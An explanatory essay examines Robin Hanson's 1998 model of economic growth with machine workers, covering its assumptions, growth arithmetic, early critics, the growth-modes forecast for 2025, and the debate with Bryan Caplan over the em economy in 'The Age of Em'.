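# Robin Hanson's "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" and the debate over explosive growth

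## The question Hanson asked in 1998 and what the model assumes

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* is a short theoretical paper about what would happen to economic growth, wages and population if machines could do people's work. Hanson, an American economist who has taught at George Mason University since 1999, posted a first version online in September 1998, though later writers usually date the paper to 2001. He took a standard model of economic growth and added computers that can replace workers. In the resulting model, the economy grows about ten times as fast as before, while wages fall as quickly as computer prices. The paper is an early landmark in the debate over explosive growth, which Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), defines as growth of world output above 30% a year.

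### An old disagreement about machines

Machines have mostly made workers more valuable. New technology has tended to raise demand for skilled labour, and computers seem to have strengthened this tendency. In 1998 most economists expected it to continue indefinitely, though a minority had long expected otherwise.

David Ricardo was the first of them, though a reluctant one. In a chapter on machinery added to the third edition (1821) of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he withdrew his earlier opinion that labour-saving machines benefit every class. In his example, a capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on hiring workers. One year, half the workers build a machine instead of producing food and necessaries. The capitalist still makes the usual £2,000 profit and ends the year as rich as before, but much of the wealth is now in the machine.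 Only £5,500 remains to hire labour, so employment falls. Ricardo did expect later savings to re-employ some of the displaced workers, and he thought it unwise for any country to discourage machinery. In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), Paul Samuelson used a formal model to confirm that machinery can reduce both wages and output.

Hanson also counts John Maynard Keynes among the economists who forecast that machines would replace most labour, which slightly overstates Keynes's view. Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) popularised the phrase "technological unemployment", but Keynes called such unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" on the way to abundance and a fifteen-hour working week.

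Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, was much blunter. In *The Distribution of Work and Income* (1982), published in Scientific American, he argued that machines were taking over mental work as they had once taken over muscular work, and that human labour might therefore lose its place as the main factor of production. A year later, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he compared workers to horses. A farmer could not have kept his horses and put off buying a tractor by feeding them fewer oats. Similarly, a wage cut cannot save the job of a worker who costs more to keep than the machine costs to run.

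So far, Leontief's fears about jobs have not come true. American unemployment stood above 10% when the article appeared, and Conversable Economist counts several later periods at 5.5% or below, though income inequality did widen. Median real wages have not fallen as Leontief feared either, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. But horses also did well for a while, because better carriages made them more useful before cars replaced them. Computer scientists such as Nils Nilsson expected human labour to follow the same path, and Hanson wanted a model in which machines could first make workers more useful and later replace them.

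### The economics the model needs

A production function is a rule for calculating output from the quantities of inputs. For example, suppose a bakery's daily output is 100 loaves times the square root of the number of bakers times the square root of the number of ovens. Four bakers with four ovens then make 400 loaves a day.

The marginal product of an input is what one more unit of it adds. A fifth baker would bring the total to 447 loaves, so a baker's marginal product is about 47 loaves. In a competitive market, employers bid wages up to the marginal product and no further. Hanson's model sets wages this way.

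Ovens and bakers are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. With nine ovens instead of four, a fifth baker adds about 71 loaves. A substitute takes another input's place. If twelve robots that can do everything a baker does join the four bakers, still with four ovens, output doubles to 800 loaves, but one more baker now adds only about 25. In this small version of Hanson's result, the bakery is richer but a baker's labour is worth roughly half what it was.

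The square roots make this a Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. A square root is a power of 0.5. This exponent is called the input's product share, and it determines how strongly output responds to the input, so 1% more bakers means about 0.5% more bread. If the exponents add up to one, the product share is also the fraction of output that pays for the input, so bakers here would earn half the value of the bread. If the exponents add up to less than one, the bakery has diminishing returns to all its inputs together. With exponents of 0.4 each, doubling both the bakers and the ovens would give only 1.74 times the bread.

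A Cobb-Douglas function also sets the elasticity of substitution to one. This elasticity measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. The bakery could lose half its bakers and still make 400 loaves by doubling its ovens to eight. With an elasticity below one, extra ovens would help less and less, and the shortage of bakers would become a bottleneck.

Growth models also differ in where better technology comes from. Growth is exogenous if the bakery's recipes improve by 1% a year whatever the bakery does. It is endogenous if the recipes improve with every loaf baked, because baking more then improves them faster, which leads to further growth.

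### One job and all the others

Hanson reconciles the two views by separating a computer's effect on the person whose job it takes from its effect on everyone else. The many kinds of job in an economy complement one another, so when one is done better, the others become more valuable. Within any single job, however, a computer can replace a person. A machine that does the bookkeeping takes a bookkeeper's job and makes the salesman, the engineer and the driver a little more productive.

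Which effect is stronger depends on how many jobs computers already do. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, almost everyone works in the remaining jobs, and wages rise with the economy. As computers get cheaper, they do more jobs. Once they do most of them, human labour matters little to total output, and workers compete with machines whose price keeps falling. Wages then fall too, unless the owners of capital place a special value on services that only humans can provide. In this account, computers do the same tasks more and more cheaply, and there is no particular day on which somebody invents machine intelligence, meaning computers able to do a human labourer's work.

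Two centuries of rising wages cannot refute the prediction, because the model implies that wages rise for a long time before they fall. This also makes the prediction hard to test. An economist who expects machines always to complement labour would have predicted much the same history up to 1998 as one who accepts Hanson's account.

### What the model takes for granted

Hanson called the paper's growth estimates conservative. Whether they are depends on the assumptions, which do not all lean the same way.

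- Returns diminish to all inputs together. This holds growth down, and Hanson points out that growth theorists often assume constant or even increasing returns. It also keeps growth from accelerating without end, so that there is a steady rate to calculate.
- General technology improves at a given rate. This too holds growth down. An economy that grew ten times faster would presumably discover things faster, and the main model leaves that out.
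- Computer prices fall steadily, and go on falling. This pushes growth up and wages down. Once machines supply most of the labour, cheaper computers mean cheaper workers, so a stall in hardware progress would weaken both results.
- Machine workers multiply as fast as employers want them. This has the same two effects and is probably the boldest assumption in the paper. People take decades to raise and train. In the model, labour becomes something that investors can order in any quantity, like trucks.
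- The interest rate stays constant while the economy grows steadily. Hanson needs this to get a steady growth path. In practice investors who expect to be far richer soon would probably demand higher returns, and rates would climb during the changeover. A single rise of that kind would delay the fast growth and slow the fall in wages, but would leave the eventual growth rate alone.
- Capital never wears out. This makes the economy larger at every date than it would really be. It does little to the long-run growth rate, because an economy that loses a constant fraction of its machines each year can still grow at the same pace from a lower level.
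- Investors can produce capital instantly and use it at once. This flatters the speed of the transition most of all. A power station that takes five years to build is a minor nuisance in an economy that doubles every sixteen years and a serious one in an economy that doubles every eighteen months.
- Nobody creates new kinds of job. Hanson admits the omission without saying which way it cuts, and it could cut either way. New work at which people excel would support wages and keep slow-growing human labour important, whereas new work for machines would add to output and do nothing for wages.

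"Conservative" therefore fairly describes Hanson's treatment of technology and returns to scale, but it fits his assumptions about the machine population and how easily factories can be built much less well. The estimates are cautious only if one already grants that machines can do nearly all human work and that nothing physical or political limits their number.

### The paper's history and its first critics

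Hanson announced the paper as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) on 30 September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of radical future technology. The abstract described machines that would substitute for human labour "rather than complement" it. Hanson's web page *The Economics of Science Fiction* lists the retitled paper under October 1998, with an abstract in which machines both substitute for human labour and complement it. On the same page, Hanson suggests that the field was so empty because academics avoid the distant future to set themselves apart from the wishful thinkers who dominate the subject, while the engineers who do write about it tend to know little social science.

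Bibliographies often list the paper as Hanson (2001), although the version in circulation cites nothing later than 1998. It never appeared in a journal. Hanson's CV dates it to 1998 and lists it under "other", separate from peer-reviewed and edited work, with 69 citations by April 2022. Readers can check the algebra by hand. A referee would have been more useful for questioning the assumptions, and people on the mailing list did some of that.

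On 4 October Doug Bailey asked whether endogenous growth would better suit an economy with advanced AI, and whether diminishing returns would survive once capital consisted largely of knowledge. Hanson replied the next day that these were one question, since endogenous models work by removing diminishing returns. They also make it easy to produce large changes in growth, and economists agree less about how to build them. Hanson had chosen exogenous growth "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications".

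Bailey accepted this but argued that intelligent software might manage factories and finance so much better than people do that existing capital would yield far more. Hanson answered that a fall in the price of computation already covered such gains. But cheaper computation captures the benefit only if the production function gives computers enough weight. Another member, J. Maxwell Legg, objected that it would be better to look at a wider range of models. Hanson replied that he meant the exogenous model as "more of a lower bound on growth rates" and not as the closest match to reality. In the version now in circulation, Hanson thanks Bailey and includes a variant in which technology improves with production experience. He set this variant aside because its growth effects are far larger.

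Joe Jenkins asked why Hanson had assumed "a state of slavery for the sentient beings". Hanson replied that the paper didn't assume this and that its results would be the same either way. According to the paper, investors will pay for a new machine worker if its earnings repay them, whether they own the machine or lend money to a machine that owns itself. Growth and wages are the same in both cases, but the income goes to different people, and the law might well affect how many such workers anyone could make.

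Jenkins doubted that minds would tolerate thousands of copies of themselves, and suspected that social and political resistance might stop the whole process. Hanson referred Jenkins to a 1994 essay on simulated human brains, *If Uploads Come First*, according to which the process needs only a few willing individuals. Anyone content to be copied can keep making copies, each borrowing money for its own hardware, until wages in that trade fall to the lowest level the copies will accept. Other people's reluctance makes little difference unless they forcibly prevent the copying. Hanson granted that governments might do that, but thought the first step was to work out what would happen if they did not.

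Mike Lorrey made the opposite argument about slavery. If machines worked for nothing, he said, humans would live like aristocrats, which contradicted the paper's apparent prediction of poverty for all. Hanson denied predicting this. The model determines what an hour of labour earns but not who owns the machines, so humans might enjoy all of the economy's consumption or no more per head than the machines do.

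## How the model gets from 4.3% to 45% growth a year

The simplest version of the model has one equation for world output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is yearly output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, and M is ordinary computers, which make workers more productive without replacing them. K is every other kind of capital, from factories to education. This is the Cobb-Douglas function from the bakery example with more inputs. Hanson sets the product shares α, β and γ at .25, .5 and .02, which add up to .77, so doubling every input would raise output by only 71%.

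Hanson adds machine intelligence to the model through the labour term, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is machine labour. Because the two are added, an employer chooses between them only on cost. A machine worker has the same price, P, as an ordinary computer.

### When machine workers start to pay

Anything an investor buys has to earn the interest rate, I. A computer has to earn more, because it loses value as newer ones get cheaper. Hanson's condition is that a computer's marginal product equals (I − ln′P)P, where P is the computer's price and ln′ means the continuous growth rate of whatever follows it. Computer prices therefore fall at the rate −ln′P, which is 34.7% a year if they halve every two years. At 5% interest, a $10,000 computer must then bring in about $3,970 a year, while a $10,000 investment in a factory has to bring in only $500.

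While computers are expensive, a machine worker would have to earn far more than a human wage, so nobody builds one and U is zero. People do all the labour, and their wage is αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per head. With Hanson's numbers, this wage rises by 2.8% a year. The amount a machine worker would have to earn halves every two years. If it is a hundred times the human wage today, the two will be equal in about twelve years.

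From then on, investors buy machine workers until the last one earns just enough to repay its cost. Employers can hire either kind of worker, so they will not pay a person more than that. Wages therefore fall with computer prices. Even a jump in the interest rate from 5% to 45% would delay this fall by only two years, because each dollar spent on computers would have to earn twice as much, and computer prices halve every two years.

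Cheaper computers bring this moment closer, but they are not strictly necessary in the model. The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that rising wages would eventually make machine workers profitable even if the machines never became cheaper.

### The growth formula

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of technology plus the sum of each input's growth rate multiplied by its product share. In steady growth, K grows as fast as output. The number of computers grows at the rate of output plus the rate at which their price falls, because the same fraction of output buys more of them every year.

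The transition changes how labour grows. Before it, labour grows only as fast as the human population. Afterwards nearly all labour is machine labour, which grows like any other stock of computers. Putting these rates together gives Hanson's formula for steady growth:

ln′Y = (ln′A + α̃ ln′H − γ̃ ln′P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Before the transition, α̃ is .25 and γ̃ is .02, the original shares of labour and computers. Afterwards, α̃ is zero and γ̃ is .27, because labour's whole share now goes to machines that investors can buy at computer prices. Hanson assumes that population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years.

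| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | .0100 | .0100 |
| Human population (α̃ × .015) | .0038 | 0 |
| Cheaper computers (γ̃ × .3466) | .0069 | .0936 |
| Sum of the three | .0207 | .1036 |
| Divided by 1 − β − γ̃ | .48 | .23 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

These are continuous rates, so an economy growing at 45% is actually 57% larger after a year.

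### Where the tenfold rise comes from

Hanson does not break the rise down, but his formula lets us do so. The numerator becomes five times as large because falling computer prices now affect 27% of production instead of 2%. The denominator shrinks by a factor of 2.1, which strengthens a feedback loop in which more output funds more capital and more capital produces more output. Once investors can also buy labour, a larger part of production becomes part of this loop.

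If computer prices stayed constant, growth under the formula would rise only from 2.9% to 4.3% a year, and wages would level off rather than fall. Most of the explosion therefore comes from falling computer prices, and much less from machine workers' ability to multiply. Hanson later gave that ability more weight, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that making workers as fast as needed "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". With the earlier paper's main parameters, it multiplies growth by only 1.5.

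The assumption about prices has held up fairly well. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, Hanson's formula gives growth of just over 50% a year after the transition. Across the interval, growth ranges from 40% to a little over 60%. However, the record covers only three years, and progress was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips replaced the old one.

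Buyers also pay more when chips are scarce. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Hanson's assumption of instant production rules out such shortages. A real rush to employ machine workers would probably cause them, which would slow growth and protect human wages for a while.

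### Wages, machine numbers and human incomes

After the transition, wages halve every two years, and Hanson notes that they might fall below what a human needs to live on. Total pay for labour, human and machine together, stays a constant fraction of output, so if output grows at 45% a year while pay per worker falls at 35%, the number of workers must grow at about 80%. The machine workforce then doubles roughly every ten months, and output per worker falls as fast as wages do. Hanson calls this Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth tends to hold living standards down.

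If humanity keeps a constant fraction of all capital, though, its income grows as fast as the economy. For example, a household might get nine tenths of its income from wages and one tenth from capital. If it keeps its share of the world's capital, then at Hanson's rates its income falls by about 30% in the first two and a half years, recovers before the end of the fifth, and is nine times its original level after ten. The income of a household that owns no capital never recovers. Keeping a constant share is hard because a family has to reinvest as much of its returns as other owners do. Families that live off their capital while the economy doubles every eighteen months will soon own a very small share of the world's capital.

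The software entrepreneur Martin Ford thought this combination impossible. In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), he argued that workers are also consumers, so consumption must collapse if wages do. Investment would then collapse too, because firms invest in the expectation of later sales. Ford thought capital income could not make up for the lost wages, because assets are worth only what investors expect them to earn, and investors would expect very little as consumers disappeared. He recalled that some very rich people bought gold during the financial crisis and had it shipped to their estates.

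Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that if labour's share of income falls, capital's share must rise, and firms can then produce what the owners of capital want. He is right about the accounting, since all output is somebody's income. But Ford worries that the owners might not spend that income, and the model assumes that they either consume it or invest it in new capital. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a slump is during the changeover. It does show that low wages don't hinder growth if owners keep investing.

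### Three changes to the model

If the product shares are a fifth larger, the economy eventually doubles in less than six months. Hanson lowers the growth of general technology in this case so that growth before the transition stays the same. The shares add up to .92, and the bottom of the fraction falls from .23 to .08. A modest change in the shares, which economists can only estimate roughly, makes growth more than three times as fast.

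If exclusively human jobs keep a product share of .05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Growth is still 31% a year, just above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The effect on wages is much larger. Once people have crowded into those jobs, their wages grow by nearly 30% a year instead of halving every two years.

In Hanson's variant with learning by doing, general technology A rises with total past output raised to the power φ, and computer prices fall with the total past use of computers raised to the power ψ. Values of .23 and .89 reproduce the familiar sixteen-year doubling time. The growth formula becomes:

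ln′Y = α̃ ln′H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

The posted text has a misprint just before this formula. It gives −ln′P = ψ ln′Y, but the formula requires −ln′P = ψ ln′M, because computer prices depend on experience with computers, not with output in general.

This version of the model is very sensitive to small changes in α̃. If α̃ falls from .25 to .241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. In the main model, the same change shortens it only to 14 years. At .24, there is no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit. This happens because dividing γ̃ by 1 − ψ multiplies it by about nine, so each .01 of product share that passes from people to machines lowers the fraction's denominator by about .09. The denominator starts at only about .09.

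A fall from .25 to .24 means machines take over one twenty-fifth of human work. They have probably taken over that much since 1998, yet world growth has not exploded. Either these parameters are wrong or new kinds of human work have made up for the loss.

### A moving border between human and machine work

In the simplest model, computers become able to compete for every human job at once. Hanson's second model makes this change gradual. It arranges all jobs on a line from 0 to 1, in order of how large an advantage people have over computers. At any time, computers do all the jobs below a border, b, and people do all those above it. At the border, a person costs as much as the computers needed to do the same work. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up.

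Every job still complements all the others, with an elasticity of substitution of one, so a shortage in one job never becomes a hard bottleneck. The growth formula also survives, except that α̃ and γ̃ now change gradually. Together they make up .27, and computers' part of this is simply the fraction of jobs they do. The simplest model's starting point corresponds to computers doing about 7% of jobs. Hanson gives no figures for the stages in between, but his formula yields them if the border is held still at each one:

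| Jobs done by computers | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 25% | 8.4% | 8.2 years |
| 50% | 16% | 4.3 years |
| 75% | 27% | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 37% | 1.9 years |
| 100% | 45% | 1.5 years |

Half of the increase in growth comes after computers do 70% of jobs. While computers are taking over more jobs, growth is somewhat faster than these figures, because each newly automated job adds to output.

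As the border between human and computer jobs moves, wages rise for a long time and later fall. A person's wage depends on output per head multiplied by the fraction of jobs that people still do. When computers go from 10% of jobs to 15%, the human fraction shrinks only from 90% to 85%, and economic growth soon offsets the loss, but when they go from 90% to 95%, the human fraction halves from 10% to 5%.

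How far wages eventually fall depends on the jobs at the top of the line. If there is a limit to how much better than computers people can be at any job, wages must eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. But wages can rise forever if people's advantage keeps increasing steeply enough towards the top. Hanson's equations allow both outcomes, and the paper doesn't show which is true. In IEEE Spectrum, he compares the jobs to a landscape and the machines to a rising sea. The water climbs a steep shore slowly, but once it reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods a huge area, though a few peaks may stay dry.

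Hanson's third model separates hardware from software. A person does a job using labour and education, while a machine uses hardware and software. Only hardware gets cheaper especially fast. A single border again divides the jobs done by people from those done by machines, and growth, wages and machine numbers behave much as before.

Machines could spread quickly across a plateau, where human advantage varies little between jobs. Suppose that human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year. Computers have to overcome the threefold increase in human advantage. They also have to compete with cheaper labor, because wages fall to a third relative to output per person as people crowd into a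 third as many jobs. Computer prices relative to output per person must therefore fall to a ninth. Over four years, computer prices fall to a quarter and output per person rises 2.2-fold, which is almost exactly enough. Wages fall by about a quarter over the same period, even though output per person more than doubles.

How long the change takes depends more on the assumption about human advantage than on the fast growth in this example. If output per person grew at only 2.8% a year, the change would still take just six years. But if people's advantage were a hundred times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, it would take more than ten years even with 22% growth.

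In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, Ford imagined mass unemployment, record mortgage defaults and a financial system in danger during the four years of the example. Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but denied that disruption means falling production. His model has no mortgages, banks or unemployment, so it is not evidence for either view of those four years.

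## Growth modes, brain emulations and the forecast for 2025

Hanson's growth model describes what happens once machine workers pay for themselves, but its equations don't determine when that will happen. The paper's date of around 2025 comes from a companion project, in which he treated all of human economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. He later combined the two lines of work in his writing on ems, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. His growth forecast there was much higher than 45% a year.

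### Two million years in 54 numbers

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* credits him as the first to study output, rather than population alone, over such a long span. Most of the figures came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had converted old population estimates into output estimates by assuming that consumption per person barely changed for most of history. The output estimate for a date such as 5000 BC therefore largely reflects the estimated population at the time.

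Hanson looked for growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. To join one mode to the next he used this formula:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new parts of the economy, each growing at its own constant rate. If a is 1, the total is the sum of the two parts. If a is very large, the total equals whichever part is bigger, so the changeover is abrupt, while if a is near zero, the changeover is slow. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers competing with hunters for land and labour, whereas industry and farming improved each other.

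He also tried simply adding up four exponential curves.

| Mode | Doubling time (three modes) | Starts to dominate | Doubling time (four modes) | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

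The two versions have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8% by Hanson's measure. A single curve of ever-accelerating growth did much worse, with an error of 10%, and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson preferred the version with three modes, partly because nobody can say what the 58-year mode is. But that version is also odd, because industry doesn't overtake the older economy until 2020 and the familiar 15-year doubling time is only a stage on the way to one of 6.3 years.

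This implies a forecast for the present day, though Hanson did not state it. In his formula, growth at the crossover is the average of the two modes' rates, which comes to about 5.5% a year in 2020 and slightly more each year after that. World output actually grew by roughly 3% in 2025. Measurement explains some of the gap. About three quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so DeLong (1998) added an extra fourfold rise in output per head since then, a number he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Spread evenly over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, which is too little to close the gap.

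### How a fourth mode comes to double in weeks

According to the three-mode fit, farming economies grew 246 times as fast as hunting economies, and industry grows 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson added a third ratio from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared, so the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast as brains had. If the next mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy's doubling time will shrink from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

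The precision is an artifact of the method, since there have been only two transitions in the economy itself and the third ratio compares human output with the size of animals' heads. The four-mode fit to the same data puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave past speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold and concluded that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. But those speed-ups would shorten a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. A range close to Hanson's requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached.

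The timing of the next transition is even less certain. If each mode lasts for the same number of doublings of world output, the three-mode fit puts the transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson wrote, or in 2072 if brain growth is the guide. Counting doublings differently gives dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson also refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The four-mode version then predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, very close to the 37-fold growth in his data. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed industry's takeover in 2060. It still gave a doubling time of 6.4 years, so he concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. But this result shows only that the fit is stable, because the world economy has never grown that fast.

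The ancient data are also sparse. Only two of the 54 figures are older than 10,000 BC. They put the population at about ten thousand around two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Nearly any smooth curve can pass through so few points, and the anthropologists whose reading of the genetic evidence Hanson relied on had said only that they could not reject exponential growth. Ice ages and human evolution must have raised and lowered the population in ways that no surviving estimate captures. Farming began separately in several regions and took millennia to spread, so the single world curve may hide many local bursts and plateaus. If growth in the early eras was that irregular, the number of doublings in a mode isn't a natural quantity, and there is no reason to expect the next mode to repeat it.

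David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, described the same history without dividing it into growth modes. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he let the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, plus random shocks that feed into later growth. His estimates since 10,000 BC imply that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. On his chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. In the model's projections, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median year, and the chance that this never happens is about one in 10^69. Roodman takes this as a hint, not a literal forecast, since infinite output would break the laws of physics. He thinks it suggests that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth imply, and that it might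 collapse as well as take off.

Such models have predicted dates poorly. Roodman recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But by the time Roodman wrote, population growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that continuous acceleration and a switch to a new mode could both have produced the modern speed-up. The last two centuries fit Hanson's account better. American output per head has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, as one would expect within a mode, and Roodman admits that this is awkward for a theory of continuous acceleration. But Roodman's theory has an economic mechanism, in which a larger economy makes more discoveries and everybody can use them, while Hanson's modes are mostly a description. Hanson suggests that a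 new mode may need an economy of some minimum size or density, but that minimum can't be determined from the growth curves.

### What became of 2025

In the 1998 growth paper's one sentence on timing, Hanson reports a median prediction, based on historical trends, that the economy will begin doubling every one to two years around 2025. He mentions "large uncertainties" and uses the prediction only to argue that readers should not dismiss 45% growth out of hand. He also notes the coincidence that, on existing price trends, cheap computers would match the brain's processing power at about the same date.

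A doubling time of one to two years means continuously compounded growth of 35% to 69% a year. The world economy grew at about a tenth of the lower rate in 2025, and its growth in 2026 was also far below that range.

Hanson was already giving other dates at the time. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he told the Extropians that a faster mode might arrive "within the next 50 years or so", with a doubling time between one month and four years. That same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he argued from the supply of investment that a fast mode was about a century and a half away. He reasoned that people's impatience to consume limits growth now, while only the world's total wealth would limit investment in the fast mode. In March 2000 he announced a revision of the growth-modes paper under the subject line *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* and said that he basically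 predicted a "singularity" in the next century. In 2008 he gave the date as 2075, based on a comparison with brain growth.

A reader of Overcoming Bias complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, because most of the people who heard it will be dead by the time it comes true. People could at least check the 2025 date.

A missed median is only mild evidence against a forecast, because half of all outcomes should come after the median even if the forecaster's probabilities are right. Suppose someone in 1998 gave Hanson's projection a one in five chance of being sound, and otherwise expected no speed-up before 2026. The miss should lower that chance to about one in nine. It is much stronger evidence against the extrapolation of growth modes than against the model of machine intelligence, which predicts fast growth only once machines can take over most human work at a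 competitive price.

The missed forecast is more damaging to the belief that hardware was the main obstacle, because computing has become cheaper about as fast as Hanson assumed and the predicted growth has not followed. But if he is right about how transitions unfold, ordinary growth today is weak evidence about the 2030s. In IEEE Spectrum he calculated that a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution would take only three years from the first noticeable departure to an economy that doubles annually.

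### What an em adds to the model

In the 1998 paper, Hanson mentions two routes to machine intelligence: ordinary artificial intelligence and "uploading", his earlier word for making ems. He had described uploading in his 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to identify its cells and connections, model how each small part responds to its neighbours, and run the model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing why it works.

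The growth equations are the same for either kind of machine, but ems make several of the model's assumptions easier to picture, such as the assumption that machines could become competitive at nearly every job within a short time. A machine designed for one task may be useless at another, whereas an em would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as the person it was copied from. Once ems were cheap enough for one office job, they would be nearly cheap enough for most others.

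The price of a worker also follows the price of a computer. Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The cost of training is spread over many copies, because a firm can train a few ems intensively and copy the best. The early phase of the model, when there are no machine workers, can then naturally be read as a time when ems might already be feasible but nobody runs them, because the hardware would cost more than their work was worth.

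The model does not explain why a machine worker would accept falling pay. In his 1994 essay, Hanson explained it by natural selection. Lenders would look for capable people who are content to live on very little, since their copies would be the most likely to repay the cost of the hardware, and those people's values would soon dominate the workforce. Hanson expected this to stop short of complete misery, because selection would favour whatever spending kept a worker productive. He advised ordinary people to shift their wealth from their own future wages into shares and property, and he wanted governments to tax copies and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. He argued that a ban would give hardware time to get cheaper, so the change, when it came, would be more sudden and the first few people to be copied would have an even bigger advantage.

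All this assumed that designing artificial intelligence from scratch would be harder than copying a brain. But designed systems already do a good deal of skilled work, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. This doesn't undermine the growth equations, but it weakens predictions that depend on the workers having human personalities.

### *The Age of Em* and the one-month economy

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which ems do almost all the work. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, quotes its growth estimate at length on Econlib (2016). The estimate starts with 3D printers, some of which can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Hanson infers that today's manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.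 He also considers the growth-mode projection of a week to a month, which he calls a weak clue, and for the rest of the book he assumes that the economy doubles every month.

An economy that doubles monthly grows 4,096-fold in a year. With its main parameters, the 1998 model gave a doubling time of 18 months. For the model to give one month with the same growth in technology and the same fall in computer prices, the product shares would have to add up to almost 0.99 instead of 0.77. Doubling all the inputs would then nearly double output, an assumption Hanson deliberately avoided in 1998.

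He defends the faster figure in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias. Factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, he says, but new machines are little use without workers, who take decades to grow. If factories could make the workers too, output would rise in proportion to capital, and standard theory would allow the economy to double every month or so. The printers are poor evidence for this, because the half that a printer can't make presumably includes its motors and electronics, which need long supply chains and some of the most expensive factories in the world.

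One reader of Caplan's review asked what such an economy would produce. Hanson replied in the comments that it would mostly produce what ems need to subsist: computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

Caplan thought the estimate absurd. He wrote that "literally hundreds of bottlenecks" would slow such growth, including zoning rules, natural resources and suitable land, and that humans would have to do any crucial tasks ems were bad at, at their usual pace. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that one could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, he argued, but people eventually overcame them, and the first city or nation to overcome them in the age of em might quickly dominate the world.

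Caplan replied on Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and he put the chance of it, given ems, at one in a million or less. He has the stronger argument about monthly doubling. Past transitions show that growth can speed up a hundredfold, but they took centuries or millennia, which left time for laws and habits to change. During a two-year wait for a permit, today's economy grows by only about 6%, while one that doubles monthly would double 24 times.

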